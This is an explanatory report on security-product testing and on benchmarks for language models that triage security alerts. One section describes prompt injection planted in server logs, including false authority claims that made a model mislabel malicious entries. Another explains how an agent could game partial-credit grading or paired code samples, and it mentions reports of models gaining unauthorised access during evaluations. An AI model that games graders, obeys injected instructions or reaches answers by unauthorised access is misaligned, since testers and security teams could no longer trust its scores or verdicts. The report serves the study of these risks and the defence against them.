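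Vendors could also adjust their detection logic after the first run of each scenario and face the attack again, according to ESET, another participant. MITRE labels second-run results as such. Security teams do reconfigure their tools all the time, as ESET says in defense of the practice, but they seldom get to replay an attack they have just watched. A second-run score shows that the vendor can configure the product to detect an attack it already knows, which matters to a buyer only if somebody will do the same work on the buyer's network.

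MITRE names the groups it will imitate months ahead, which gives vendors time to prepare, so IT-Administrator calls the evaluation an open-book test. Lex Crumpton, the technical lead, explained in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that MITRE gives vendors a list of the techniques in scope but does not tell them which of these it will use. An employee of Exabeam, another security vendor, has nonetheless spoken of a "MITRE mode", meaning settings that no one would use in normal operation.

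Until 2023, MITRE measured only detection, so a product that raised an alert on everything would have done very well. Since 2024, it has mixed harmless activity into the scenarios and counted the alerts on it. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* reports that, according to William Booth, then general manager of the evaluations, some vendors in the 2024 round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. The harmless activity can be hard to distinguish from the attack. Sophos noticed that legitimate administrators in the 2025 scenario ran several of the same commands as the attacker. The attacker was identifiable from context, such as a remote login from an outside address and commands rarely run on that machine.

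Martin Zugec of the vendor Bitdefender has pointed out that these planted activities are only a small sample of what can set off a false alarm. The count does not translate into a false-positive rate for a real network, where harmless events outnumber attacks by a much larger ratio than in the test.

### One round, several sets of results

IT-Administrator recounted MITRE's raw data, including only detections that were in the two highest categories and did not follow a configuration change.

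| | Scattered Spider | Mustang Panda | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-steps | 62 | 28 | 90 |
| Median product | 21 | 19 | 33 |
| A product with uneven results | 0 | 23 | 23 |

The medians don't add up because a different product can be in the middle each time. Three products detected 89 or 90 sub-steps with no false alarms, while the weakest detected ten. The other eight products raised 40 false alarms between them. One of the better detectors raised 12 of these, and two products with below-average detection raised nine each. Products could therefore detect attacks well without raising false alarms, at least on this small network. The product in the last row detected most of the malware attack but none of the cloud attack, which can't be seen from its total of 23.

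The vendors report quite different figures. Sophos advertises 100% detection and explains in a footnote that the figure comes from the run after the configuration change. CrowdStrike (2025) claims 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives, which would fit one of the three best products in the strict count. ESET reports a detection score of 66.67%, or 60 of the 90 sub-steps, and argues that labelling every attacker action does little to help an analyst. It prefers a few alerts that describe the important events, and grouped the whole Mustang Panda scenario into one incident.

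ESET has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument is partly right. A security team needs to discover the intrusion, and one clear early alert may be enough. A detection rate per sub-step is therefore hard to interpret, just as a rate per flow is. The number of alerts also matters. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an outside analysis of the round, found that CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET generated only a handful of detections per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds. The consoles may hide some of the less severe detections, but hundreds of alerts for one attack on 14 machines would still take analysts a long time to read.

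Nine of the eleven vendors also entered the protection tests. MITRE planned seven protection tests but dropped the one on identity systems because an attacker's changes were too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. Another of the seven contained only harmless activity, and Forrester reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Cybereason still advertised 100% accuracy. The claim may have referred only to the detection tests, but a buyer who read only the headline would not learn that Cybereason had blocked harmless activity.

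Claims about the protection results differ even more. ESET claims a score of 100% and a tie for first place. VectorCertain, a vendor that did not take part, advertises its own product by claiming that the best of the nine blocked only 31%. It counted sub-steps before any configuration change and treated the dropped identity test as a complete failure by every vendor. Counting sub-steps can also make good protection look poor, because a product that stops an attack at its third sub-step has let two through but may still have saved the network. VectorCertain reports that five of the nine products blocked nothing in the cloud test, which, if correct, would be worrying under any method of counting.

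### Why MITRE publishes no ranking

MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, an older statement of the programme's aims, describes each evaluation as a collaboration in which MITRE helps a vendor show how its product detects an attack. Because vendors approach detection in different ways, MITRE declined to publish scores, rankings or ratings. There is a good case for this, since MITRE would have to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed sub-step, and whether cloud attacks matter more than malware. A company with no cloud servers would weigh cloud attacks and malware differently from one that uses only cloud servers.

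MITRE does not rank the products it evaluates, but vendors use the results to rank themselves. Forrester described how, after an earlier round, one vendor emailed within minutes to announce that it had "dominated" the evaluation. MITRE has responded by publishing the data, letting others analyse it and endorsing none of the analyses. However, Forrester reports that many security practitioners struggle to interpret so much data. In practice, therefore, vendors decide how to weight the results, and each can do so in a way that favours its own product.

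MITRE appears to have reconsidered. In announcing its sessions at a March conference, it advertised the 2026 round as having "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". At least one vendor, Field Effect (2026), has said it will take part. MITRE published the previous round's results in December, and no results from the new round seem to be public as of early October 2026.

### The vendors who left

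Participation in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round in June of that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. Microsoft had earlier used its results for promotion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*. SC Media reports that the three companies objected to the resources the evaluation demands. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, gave Infosecurity Magazine a further explanation, saying that MITRE tries to make the test harder each year and sometimes gets the balance wrong.

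A vendor may stay away because it expects a poor result or because it is short of engineers, and outsiders can't tell which. The eleven products may therefore be better or worse than the market as a whole. Vendors also have a reason to take part, since ESET notes that some customers treat the evaluation as a kind of certificate and turn away vendors without one. IT-Administrator suggests that buyers ask instead for participation in any independent test within the past three years. That would avoid excluding Microsoft for its absence from one round, but it is a very weak requirement, since the product that detected only ten of 90 sub-steps would meet it.

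Some large vendors have moved to a rival, PIVOT, which the British testing company SE Labs launched in September 2026 with Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. Its testers follow each attack from start to finish and record how far the attacker gets, so the results can distinguish products that stop an intrusion from those that only detect it. Unlike MITRE, SE Labs will publish rankings, according to Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support new testing model* (2026). Poireault reports that the first results are due in January 2027.

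### The AMTSO standard

Any tester can make mistakes, such as installing a product incorrectly or counting a harmless file as malware. To address this, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers, has a standard that requires testers to notify vendors, disclose the test plan and give vendors a chance to comment.

SecureIQLab (2026), a laboratory in Texas and a member of AMTSO, announced its method in March 2026, scheduled active testing from 18 May and set 22 June as the date from which vendors could dispute the findings. It describes its plan as compliant with version 1.3 of the standard.

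Compliance concerns how the tester treats vendors. The tester still decides which attacks to run, how many harmless events to include and what score counts as a pass, so a compliant test could still be far too easy. Advance notice lets vendors correct an unsuitable configuration, but it also lets them tune the product to the test. A tester can limit such tuning by disclosing the method while keeping the particular attacks secret.

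### Two methods for products that protect AI

SecureIQLab's timetable is for a test of AI firewalls, which protect AI systems, whereas intrusion detectors use AI to protect networks. An AI firewall checks what users send to a language model and what the model returns, and tries to stop prompt injection or leaks of private data. Results for one kind of product are not evidence about the other. The test methods are still relevant here because companies now use language models to investigate alerts, and those models may need protection too.

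SecureIQLab planned to test up to 20 vendors in 32 scenarios.

| Part of the test | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text going into the model | 8 | Prompt injection, leaks of personal data |
| Text coming out | 13 | Extraction of private data, invented citations |
| Documents the model looks up | 3 | Poisoned documents |
| False positives | 8 | Harmless prompts that quote malicious text, input in several languages |

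A product loses marks if it blocks an attack without recording it, because the security team would then have nothing to investigate. A quarter of the scenarios test for false positives, which is a clear improvement on the MITRE rounds before 2024. SecureIQLab's announcement does not give the number of prompts in each of these eight scenarios, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. With one prompt per scenario, a firewall that blocks 30% of harmless prompts would still pass all eight about 6% of the time.

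NSS Labs (2026), another Texan laboratory, announced its own programme two days before SecureIQLab. The draft covered seven dimensions, and the version that NSS Labs released in April has eight:

- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience of the system
- accuracy in enforcing policies
- security of agents and the tools they call
- records for auditors
- speed and capacity
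- integration with different models

Vendors do not see all the test cases in advance, which makes tuning harder than in MITRE's evaluations. NSS Labs plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations, but variations of one prompt may resemble each other as closely as the port scans in CIC-IDS2017, so the number is less informative than it seems.

NSS Labs tests each product only on the features its vendor has publicly documented. This is fair to specialised products, but a vendor can avoid a difficult test by not documenting the relevant feature. Two products with the same score may therefore have faced different tests. NSS Labs accepts this and does not intend to name a winner.

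SecureIQLab advertises its method as the first independent one for AI firewalls, and NSS Labs advertises its own as one of the most comprehensive and rigorous to date. Neither announcement includes results for any product, so they offer no evidence yet of whether the methods can distinguish good AI firewalls from bad ones. SecureIQLab was aiming to publish before the Black Hat USA conference in summer 2026.

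### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

A tester that depends on vendors for income has a reason to keep them happy. Poireault describes MITRE's evaluations as backed by the US Department of Defense. MITRE claims a "conflict-free perspective", though its announcement of the 2025 results mentions neither its funders nor any fees for participants. Even if it charges no fees, MITRE has some reason to please vendors, because the programme cannot continue if they all leave.

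SecureIQLab says that it funds its AI firewall test entirely itself and that vendors have no influence on the results. Its announcement does not explain how the laboratory earns that money, and vendors might buy its other services. NSS Labs develops and runs its tests with help from its lead partner, Keysight Technologies. Keysight sells network-testing equipment, so it benefits if companies test more, but it has no obvious stake in which firewall does best. The announcements do not state whether Keysight or the tested vendors contribute money.

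For PIVOT, SE Labs will let analysts from Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence before publication. This is a better safeguard than a promise of independence, but letting anyone examine the data, as MITRE does, would be better still.

Control over publication can bias the record even when the testing is sound. *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), from the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, reports that 11 of 14 products reached the laboratory's 92% threshold in 50 multi-stage attacks, but names only those 11. A buyer who can't find a product on the list can't tell whether it failed or never entered. Failing therefore does a vendor little harm, which encourages vendors to take part but makes the certificate less useful for ruling products out.

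### What a product test can tell a buyer

Product tests avoid several weaknesses of the academic benchmarks. The attackers run real programs against real machines, so the traffic is always possible, whereas an altered row in a table may not correspond to possible traffic. The test covers the sensors, rules, model and alerts together, including failures that occur between them. For example, an intruder might work from a company device without the product installed. MITRE included such unmanaged devices in 2025, and Forrester found that they were a blind spot for many vendors.

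However, the attackers in these tests are not adaptive. MITRE's testers imitate what a known group did in the past and do not study each product and redesign the attack until it gets through. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, written about an earlier round, argues that detecting an attack modelled on a known group should be the minimum for a security product. Secret test cases, such as those at NSS Labs, stop vendors from adapting to the test but do not make the attacks adaptive. The researchers who broke thirteen image defences needed a separate attack for each one, and no product test described here requires testers to design an attack for each product.

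The tests also do not use the customer's own traffic. A script generated the harmless activity on MITRE's 14 machines, and a product that raised few or no alerts there may raise thousands at a company with unusual software. A buyer can measure this only by running the product on its own network, in the configuration it intends to keep, and counting the alerts over a few weeks.

Finally, the results go out of date. MITRE runs its enterprise evaluation once a year, while vendors update their rules and retrain their models far more often. The product a company buys in October 2026 may therefore differ greatly from the one MITRE attacked in 2025. An update may have improved it or broken something that used to work, but the vendor can still advertise the old score. Buyers could ask vendors to repeat a published attack on the current version. MITRE makes this easier than most testers because it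 releases the set-up of its test network under an open licence.

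## Benchmarks for language models that work as security analysts

Some companies now use language models to decide whether the alerts raised by security products matter. The model queries the logs, reaches a verdict, and may propose a response, such as disconnecting a laptop. Much of this work is triage, in which the model either closes an alert or escalates it to a human analyst. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a wrong closure can let an attack continue. Most benchmarks cover only part of this job.

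### CyberSOCEval: reading the evidence

The simplest tests check whether a model understands evidence collected by others. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) ran malicious Windows programs on an isolated machine and recorded what they did. A language model drafted 609 multiple-choice questions about the records, and security experts checked and edited them. The model under test receives a record and must pick every correct option from a list of up to ten. Another 588 questions are about 45 published reports on attackers.

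In one illustrative example, the record lists the programs that a supposed invoice scanner started, the files it wrote and the addresses it contacted. One question asks which of four Windows functions is the clearest sign of process injection, in which malware runs its code inside another program. The answer is CreateRemoteThread, which starts a task in another process. A model could know this without reading the record. The real records are much longer, but shortening them hardly changed the scores. Likewise, a system in *CT0* (2026) scored 20.1% when it read only half of each record's fields and 20.7% when it read them all. Testers could measure how much the records affect scores by asking the questions without them.

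The models that Deason and colleagues tested answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of the questions about reports. Cyber Security News had reported lower malware scores, 15% to 28%, before a Microsoft team found a bug in the benchmark's code. The corrected scores still understate how accurately the models judge individual options, because a model must pick all the right options and no wrong ones. If its errors were independent, a model that judged each of ten options with 90% accuracy would get about 35% of such questions right (0.9^10).

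The tested models predate GPT-5 and Claude 4. *CT0* reports newer scores of 17.2% to 25.7% on 478 of the malware questions, but it compares ways of combining a lightweight decision stage with a text-generating one, so its scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest current models would do.

### ExCyTIn-Bench: finding the evidence

Analysts usually have to find the evidence themselves. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, in Microsoft's cloud and stored the logs in a database of 57 tables. The model has to work out how the tables are organised, and it has 25 turns to query them and submit an answer.

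To create the questions, Wu and colleagues linked each alert to the accounts, addresses and files it mentioned. They then picked two alerts, used one as background, and had a language model write a question whose answer was connected to the other. This produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test set.

In one sample task, the model must find an account's security identifier, a code Windows uses to recognise the account. The reference solution looks up the user's ID and uses it to find the identifier. GPT-4o took a longer route. It found the user's ID in the sign-in log, explored two email tables, obtained a message ID, and used that to find the security identifier.

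A correct answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer earns partial credit if it contains results from earlier steps in the reference solution. The last step before the answer is worth 0.4, and each earlier step is worth 0.4 times the step after it, so the second-to-last is worth 0.16.

| Model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.582 |
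| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |

Because the scoring gives partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5 may have answered well under 60% of the questions correctly. The published results stop at models from late 2025, and newer models probably score higher, since the best score is already twice GPT-4o's.

In the benchmark, other tools have already detected much of the attack. GPT-4o scored 0.459 with the alerts alone, 0.260 with both the alerts and the raw logs, and 0.213 with only the raw logs. It did best with the alerts alone because Wu and colleagues built the questions from the alert tables. The raw-log test most resembles an attack that the company's detectors missed, which is when a skilled investigator would be most useful.

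### ALERT-BENCH: closing or escalating an alert

Tsegai and colleagues tested triage itself by replaying four days of recorded logs from a network under a staged attack. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack, and had GPT-4.1 investigate each alert using five common prompting methods.

Every method wrongly closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The best was the simplest, in which the model made a few queries and then decided. The model missed attacks partly because it often treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless. With a method called ReAct, in which each result guides the next query, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when they found something. Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct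 ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which separate model instances propose a verdict, challenge it and make the decision. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and 94.8% of its escalations were correct. The second figure depends on how common attacks are, and 18% of the alerts in the sample came from attacks. AIDA escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. At these rates, AIDA would escalate about 96 real attacks and 1,170 false alarms a day in the earlier example, where a detector raises 100,098 daily alerts and 99 are real. About 8% of its escalations would be correct, and at the reported $0.109 per alert it would cost nearly $11,000 a day.

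The sample can also be sorted almost perfectly without investigating any alerts. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have an F1 of 0.99, higher than AIDA's 0.96. The remaining five attack alerts came from service scans and attempts to gain extra privileges, and AIDA caught only one of them. It did better on a second recording from the same collection, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

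### The Deception Benchmark: recognising false alarms

A model that escalates everything catches every attack but saves analysts no work. Amazon Web Services released the Deception Benchmark for this problem in September 2026 and described it in *The state of AI for security*. The benchmark tests whether models can find security flaws in code, so its error rates do not carry over to network alerts. The judgement is similar, though, because when something matches a dangerous pattern, the model must work out whether anything else makes it harmless.

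Such false alarms have already caused problems for cURL, a widely used open-source program that paid people for reporting flaws. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by mid-2025 about 20% of the reports were low-quality AI output and only about 5% were valid. In January 2026 the project's founder announced the end of the payments.

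The benchmark has 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages. AWS scores 9,695 of them, and the other 5,127 are decoys. Of the scored samples, 6,988 come in vulnerable and safe versions that differ by a subtle fix. For example, the safe version of a web page might insert a visitor's text into a database query, which is often dangerous, but prevent the text from acting as a command. In the other 2,707, the difference is in the code's surroundings, such as a network rule that blocks the attack. AWS keeps the labels secret, so anyone who wants a score must submit their answers to AWS.

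Several reviewers checked each label without seeing one another's verdicts. When they could not settle a dispute, AWS moved the sample to the unscored pool instead of changing its label. AWS repeated this process until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples. People then checked 100 random samples and found no errors. This is good evidence that most labels are right, but a check of 100 samples could still find no errors if 2% or 3% of the labels were wrong. Because the labels are secret, outsiders cannot look for mistakes as Engelen and colleagues did in CIC-IDS2017.

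AWS tested twelve models from five providers with two prompts. One asked directly whether the code was vulnerable, and the other required the model to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | False positives, direct | Missed flaws, direct | False positives, proof required | Missed flaws, proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
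| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

AWS considers a rate below 10% for both kinds of error the minimum standard for production use, and no model met it with either prompt. Under the direct prompt, Mistral Large flagged nearly all the code, safe or not, so its warnings carried almost no information. Its ratio d/f from the precision formula was about 1. The ratio was 6.6 for GPT-5.4 when it had to show an exploit, so a warning in that case multiplied the odds of a real flaw by 6.6.

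These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary code, because AWS chose hard samples. It generated samples, tested leading models on them, and discarded or made harder the ones the models easily got right. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 safe samples, a false-positive rate of 5%. If the filter keeps those 50 and only 50 of the other 950, the same model's false-positive rate on the remaining samples is 50%.

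The selection may also distort the ranking. AWS did not name the filter models in its announcement. If GPT-5.6 Sol was among them and Llama 3.3 was not, the remaining samples would include more of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes, which might partly explain why it raised more false alarms than the much older Llama 3.3.

The 52% to 71% precision that AWS reports for the direct prompt also doesn't apply to a company's own code. About half of the scored samples are vulnerable, a far higher share than in most software, which raises precision. But the safe samples are difficult, which lowers it. One effect could be much larger than the other, so a buyer can't tell from these figures what share of a tool's warnings would be correct.

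Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* cautions that AWS tested general-purpose models with single prompts, not complete products that use tools and repeated checks. AWS had already argued that more passes will not help a model that cannot recognise an effective safeguard. The triage results of Tsegai and colleagues partly support both positions. Self-review mostly turned correct verdicts into wrong ones, but AIDA's separate judge overturned 31 false alarms without reversing any correct verdicts. A well-designed product might therefore do better than the model alone, but its vendor would have to demonstrate that.

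### Instructions hidden in the logs

Models that read logs are especially exposed to prompt injection. Anyone who sends a request to a web server chooses the URL and the user-agent string, which identifies the browser, and the server logs both. An attacker can therefore include an instruction to the model in the same request as the attack, and the model will receive it when it reads the log.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether instructions planted in log entries could mislead GPT-4o-mini. The model had to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response, and 120 of the 200 entries in each test were malicious. The attacks used four strategies: open commands to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's formatting, and instructions disguised as encoded data. Open commands rarely worked, and instructions disguised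 as encoded data never did. Without any defence, however, false claims of authority led the model to classify 68% of the malicious entries as benign. Imitated formatting corrupted 96% of the summaries, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down.

They also tried three simple defences. One marks the contents of each log field as untrusted data. The other two add either a filter for suspicious phrases or a fixed list of permitted answers. The table gives the average success rate over the three tasks, first for all four strategies and then for the strategy that worked best on each task.

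| Defence | All four strategies | Best strategy for each task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% |
| Marking fields as untrusted | 17.3% | 43% |
| Marking and a phrase filter | 13.2% | 26% |
| Marking and a fixed list of answers | 11.8% | 30% |

Pandey and Bhujang call the fixed list their strongest defence, based on the average over all attack strategies. But that average includes strategies that rarely work, which a sensible attacker would drop. Against an attacker who picks the best strategy for each task, the phrase filter does slightly better, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The researchers did not test the two defences together, and they measured success only on malicious entries, so the results do not show whether the defences made the model call more harmless entries malicious.

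Pandey and Bhujang's attacker chose among four prepared strategies but could not revise the text after seeing the model's answers. This is a very weak form of adaptation, and a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often. AWS cites a stronger test, OpenAI's GPT-Red, in which a model learned to attack by practising against other models and found new attacks that leading models could not defend against. The public prompt-attack competition that Vassilev cites also suggests that current defences fail against determined people. Neither is direct evidence about security logs, where an attacker seldom sees the model's verdict and each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

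GPT-4o-mini is also an old and small model, and newer ones may resist these strategies. Pandey and Bhujang therefore recommend a safeguard that does not depend on the model's resistance. They suggest treating a model's assessment of a serious alert as advice and requiring it to cite specific log fields whenever it concludes that an event is harmless.

OpenSec scores resistance to hidden instructions, which CyberSOCEval, ExCyTIn-Bench and ALERT-BENCH do not. A model must respond to an incident while some of the evidence contains prompt injections. Barnes (2026) tested four leading models on 40 OpenSec incidents each. GPT-5.2 acted to contain the attack in every incident, usually before it had gathered enough evidence, and had a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of incidents and had a false-positive rate of 45%. All four models identified the real threat when they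 acted, but they also acted against harmless targets.

These false-positive rates measure how often a model acts too hastily, whatever the cause. OpenSec separately measures how often a model obeys an injected instruction. Both measures matter if the model can act without approval, because an attacker could try to make it shut down a healthy server.

### Different answers to the same alert

A language model can give different answers to the same input, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. A single test run conceals this. If a model escalates a particular alert with probability p, two runs agree on that alert with probability:

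agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A simple way to estimate consistency is to run the model on each alert several times, calculate the fraction of pairs of runs that agree, and average that fraction over all alerts.

Suppose two models each catch 60% of 100 attack alerts. One catches the same 60 every time, so its consistency is 100%. The other has a 60% chance of catching each alert, so its consistency is 52%, and over five runs it would catch only about eight of the 100 alerts every time. An analyst who reruns an alert to check the second model's verdict will often get the opposite answer.

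Tsegai and colleagues ran each prompting method once per alert, so their results include no such measure. With the same model and logs, all five methods caught 32 of the 225 attack alerts and all five missed 26, while the verdict on the other 167 depended on the method.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence of variation in an experiment that let GPT-4o retry failed questions. Its average reward with ReAct rose from 0.354 to 0.563 with up to three attempts. Retrying without new information can help only if the answers vary. The higher score is unrealistic because the system used the reward to decide when to try again, and no security team has such a signal. In its announcement of the benchmark, Microsoft (2025) nevertheless described newer models as approaching this score of 56.3%.

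Taking the majority verdict of three independent runs improves detection only if a single run catches the attack with a probability p above 0.5. The majority catches it with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 65% for p = 0.6 but only 35% for p = 0.4. Voting makes verdicts more consistent, whether they are right or wrong. In ALERT-BENCH, a vote over three runs missed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

Snyk, which sells code-scanning software, had models review code to test how repeatable their findings were, and found that repeatability varied with the model's configuration. Snyk compared the models' findings with those of its own scanner, which is not an independent record of the real flaws, so a model could score well by repeating the scanner's mistakes.

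Answers also change when a vendor replaces the model inside a product, and customers may not notice the replacement. In the Deception Benchmark, when the prompt required an exploit, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10.1% of the safe code and its successor, GPT-5.5, flagged 63.6%. A vendor who upgraded without changing the prompt would have had about six times as many false alarms on this code.

An update can also improve robustness. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, built from older research on prompt injection, predicted that open commands would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but they never fooled GPT-4o-mini. A vendor's report should therefore name the exact release of the model, as Tsegai and colleagues do for GPT-4.1.

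### High scores without the work

Agents (models that can use tools and take several steps) may also find ways to score well without doing the task. When Amazon released a different benchmark, aws-bench, without baseline results in August 2026, InfoQ (2026) noted growing skepticism about agent evaluations.

An agent might be able to exploit ExCyTIn-Bench's partial credit by submitting every account, address and file name it had come across. If it listed every intermediate result in a four-step solution but never found the answer, it would earn 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.624, more than Claude Opus 4.5's average. Wu and colleagues checked the automatic grading by hand and found it reliable, but they checked ordinary answers, which is only weak evidence that the grader would withstand deliberate attempts to fool it.

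Prompts can also exploit how the questions were written. Advising GPT-4o-mini to start from the alert tables, where Wu and colleagues had found the answers, raised its average reward from 0.165 to 0.290. The advice is reasonable because human analysts also start from alerts. But part of the gain may come from how the questions were written, and that part would disappear in an investigation where the alerts didn't contain the answer.

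The Deception Benchmark's secret labels and decoys make memorising the answers difficult, but a system could still exploit the public files if they contain both the vulnerable and the safe version of a piece of code. It could match the two versions and compare them to work out which is vulnerable. This is much easier than judging one version alone, as a system must when a company uses it to review its own code.

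An agent with broad access might reach the answers directly. AWS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported models gaining unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. In ExCyTIn-Bench, an agent is supposed only to send database queries and submit an answer, which gives it fewer ways to do this. Testers can reduce the risk further by storing the answers on a separate machine and reading the agent's steps as well as its final score. Tsegai and colleagues discovered from full transcripts that empty searches led to many wrong closures.

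## What standards and European law require

A vendor can usually choose which of the tests described so far to run and which scores to publish. Standards and laws could limit this choice by requiring a test and a minimum result. International robustness standards describe procedures but leave the minimum result to the company. The robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act probably does not apply to most intrusion detectors.

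### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), gives background on existing methods and imposes no requirements. CEN-CENELEC adopted the same text for Europe as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2023* (2023).

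Part 1 sets out a six-step workflow. An assessor states the robustness goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them, and decides whether the system has met the goals. The tests can be statistical, formal (proofs) or empirical (such as field trials). If the system fails, the assessor returns to an earlier step and may add goals or change the metrics. This makes sense during development, but a vendor could keep changing the metrics until the product passes.

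The choice of metric matters a great deal. Part 1 lists both balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of attacks the detector catches, FN the number of attacks it misses, FP the number of harmless events it flags, and TN the number of harmless events it ignores. The detector from the first example, which raised 99 true alerts and 99,999 false ones a day, has a balanced accuracy of 99% and an MCC of 0.03. Part 1 does not require the vendor to report the MCC.

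Part 1 warns against vague goals, such as robustness to inputs unlike the training data. Its example of a well-defined goal adds that the inputs come from the same domain, that they may be physically possible or hypothetical, and that the assessor can use certain metrics, but it includes no numbers.

Part 2, by ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods. The assessor describes the network mathematically, defines a requirement and runs a verifier to check whether the network meets it. The requirement must specify its domain, the set of inputs it covers. Part 2 describes four kinds of property, which the table applies to intrusion detection.

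| Property | Example of a question for the verifier |
|---|---|
| Stability: the output stays the same | Does the alert stand if the flow lasts up to 10% longer? |
| Sensitivity: the output varies only so much | Can the same change lower the score by more than 0.1? |
| Relevance: some inputs matter more than others | Does the time between requests count for more than the time-to-live value? |
| Reachability: an agent can or cannot get into a certain state | Can an automated responder end up disconnecting the main server? |

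A relevance check could expose shortcuts like those in the intrusion datasets. ISO/IEC acknowledges that experts may disagree about whether a ranking of inputs is acceptable, and suggests settling the matter by a vote. The assessor chooses the properties and the size of the domain, so a vendor could prove that an alert still occurs when duration changes by 1% and truthfully report that it followed the standard.

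The latest available version of Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft. ISO/IEC circulated it for comment in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) and recorded the close of voting on 28 April 2026. The text may change before publication.

The draft contains some strict rules. A company must document the conditions in which it will use the system and the perturbations it expects. It must test each perturbation separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Once the system is in use, the company must regularly collect representative data and repeat the assessment against the same thresholds. If the network keeps learning, the company must test each update on both old and new data. A vendor who followed these rules would be far more likely to notice drift than one who relied on a yearly product test.

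The company also sets the thresholds itself, but must do so before the assessment and justify them in writing. The system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. In Zaro's experiment, detection fell by about 24 percentage points for the random forest and 60 for XGBoost when an attack family was absent from training. If both had been neural networks, the first would pass and the second would fail at a threshold of 25 points, and both would pass at 65. The draft includes an instruction to consider the use case and good practice, but no figure for any kind of product.

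A bad detector can also have a small drop. One that never raises an alert detects no attacks before or after a perturbation, so its detection rate cannot drop. A buyer would need a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on the drop.

The draft covers adversarial attacks in one short clause, under which the assessor can measure how often the system misclassifies inputs within a fixed maximum perturbation, using methods such as FGSM and PGD. The clause does not require an adaptive attack or a check that real packets could produce the altered features. The draft also suggests cross-validation as a sign of robustness, though it cautions that the estimate is rough. The TESSERACT experiments showed that random splits, like those used in cross-validation, can badly overstate performance on later malware. But elsewhere the draft advises companies to keep the content of test data as independent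 of the training data as practical, which a random split of CIC-IDS2017 would not do.

None of the three parts sets a pass mark for a security product. They also apply only to neural networks, which excludes the tree-based models that did best in Zaro's experiment. An assessor could still use many of the methods on those models.

### Attack taxonomies and European standards

An assessor who follows ISO/IEC 24029 still needs to decide which attacks to consider. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) provides a common vocabulary for this. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, which include most intrusion detectors, the main classes are evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative systems, they include supply-chain attacks, direct prompting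 and indirect prompt injection, for example through instructions hidden in server logs.

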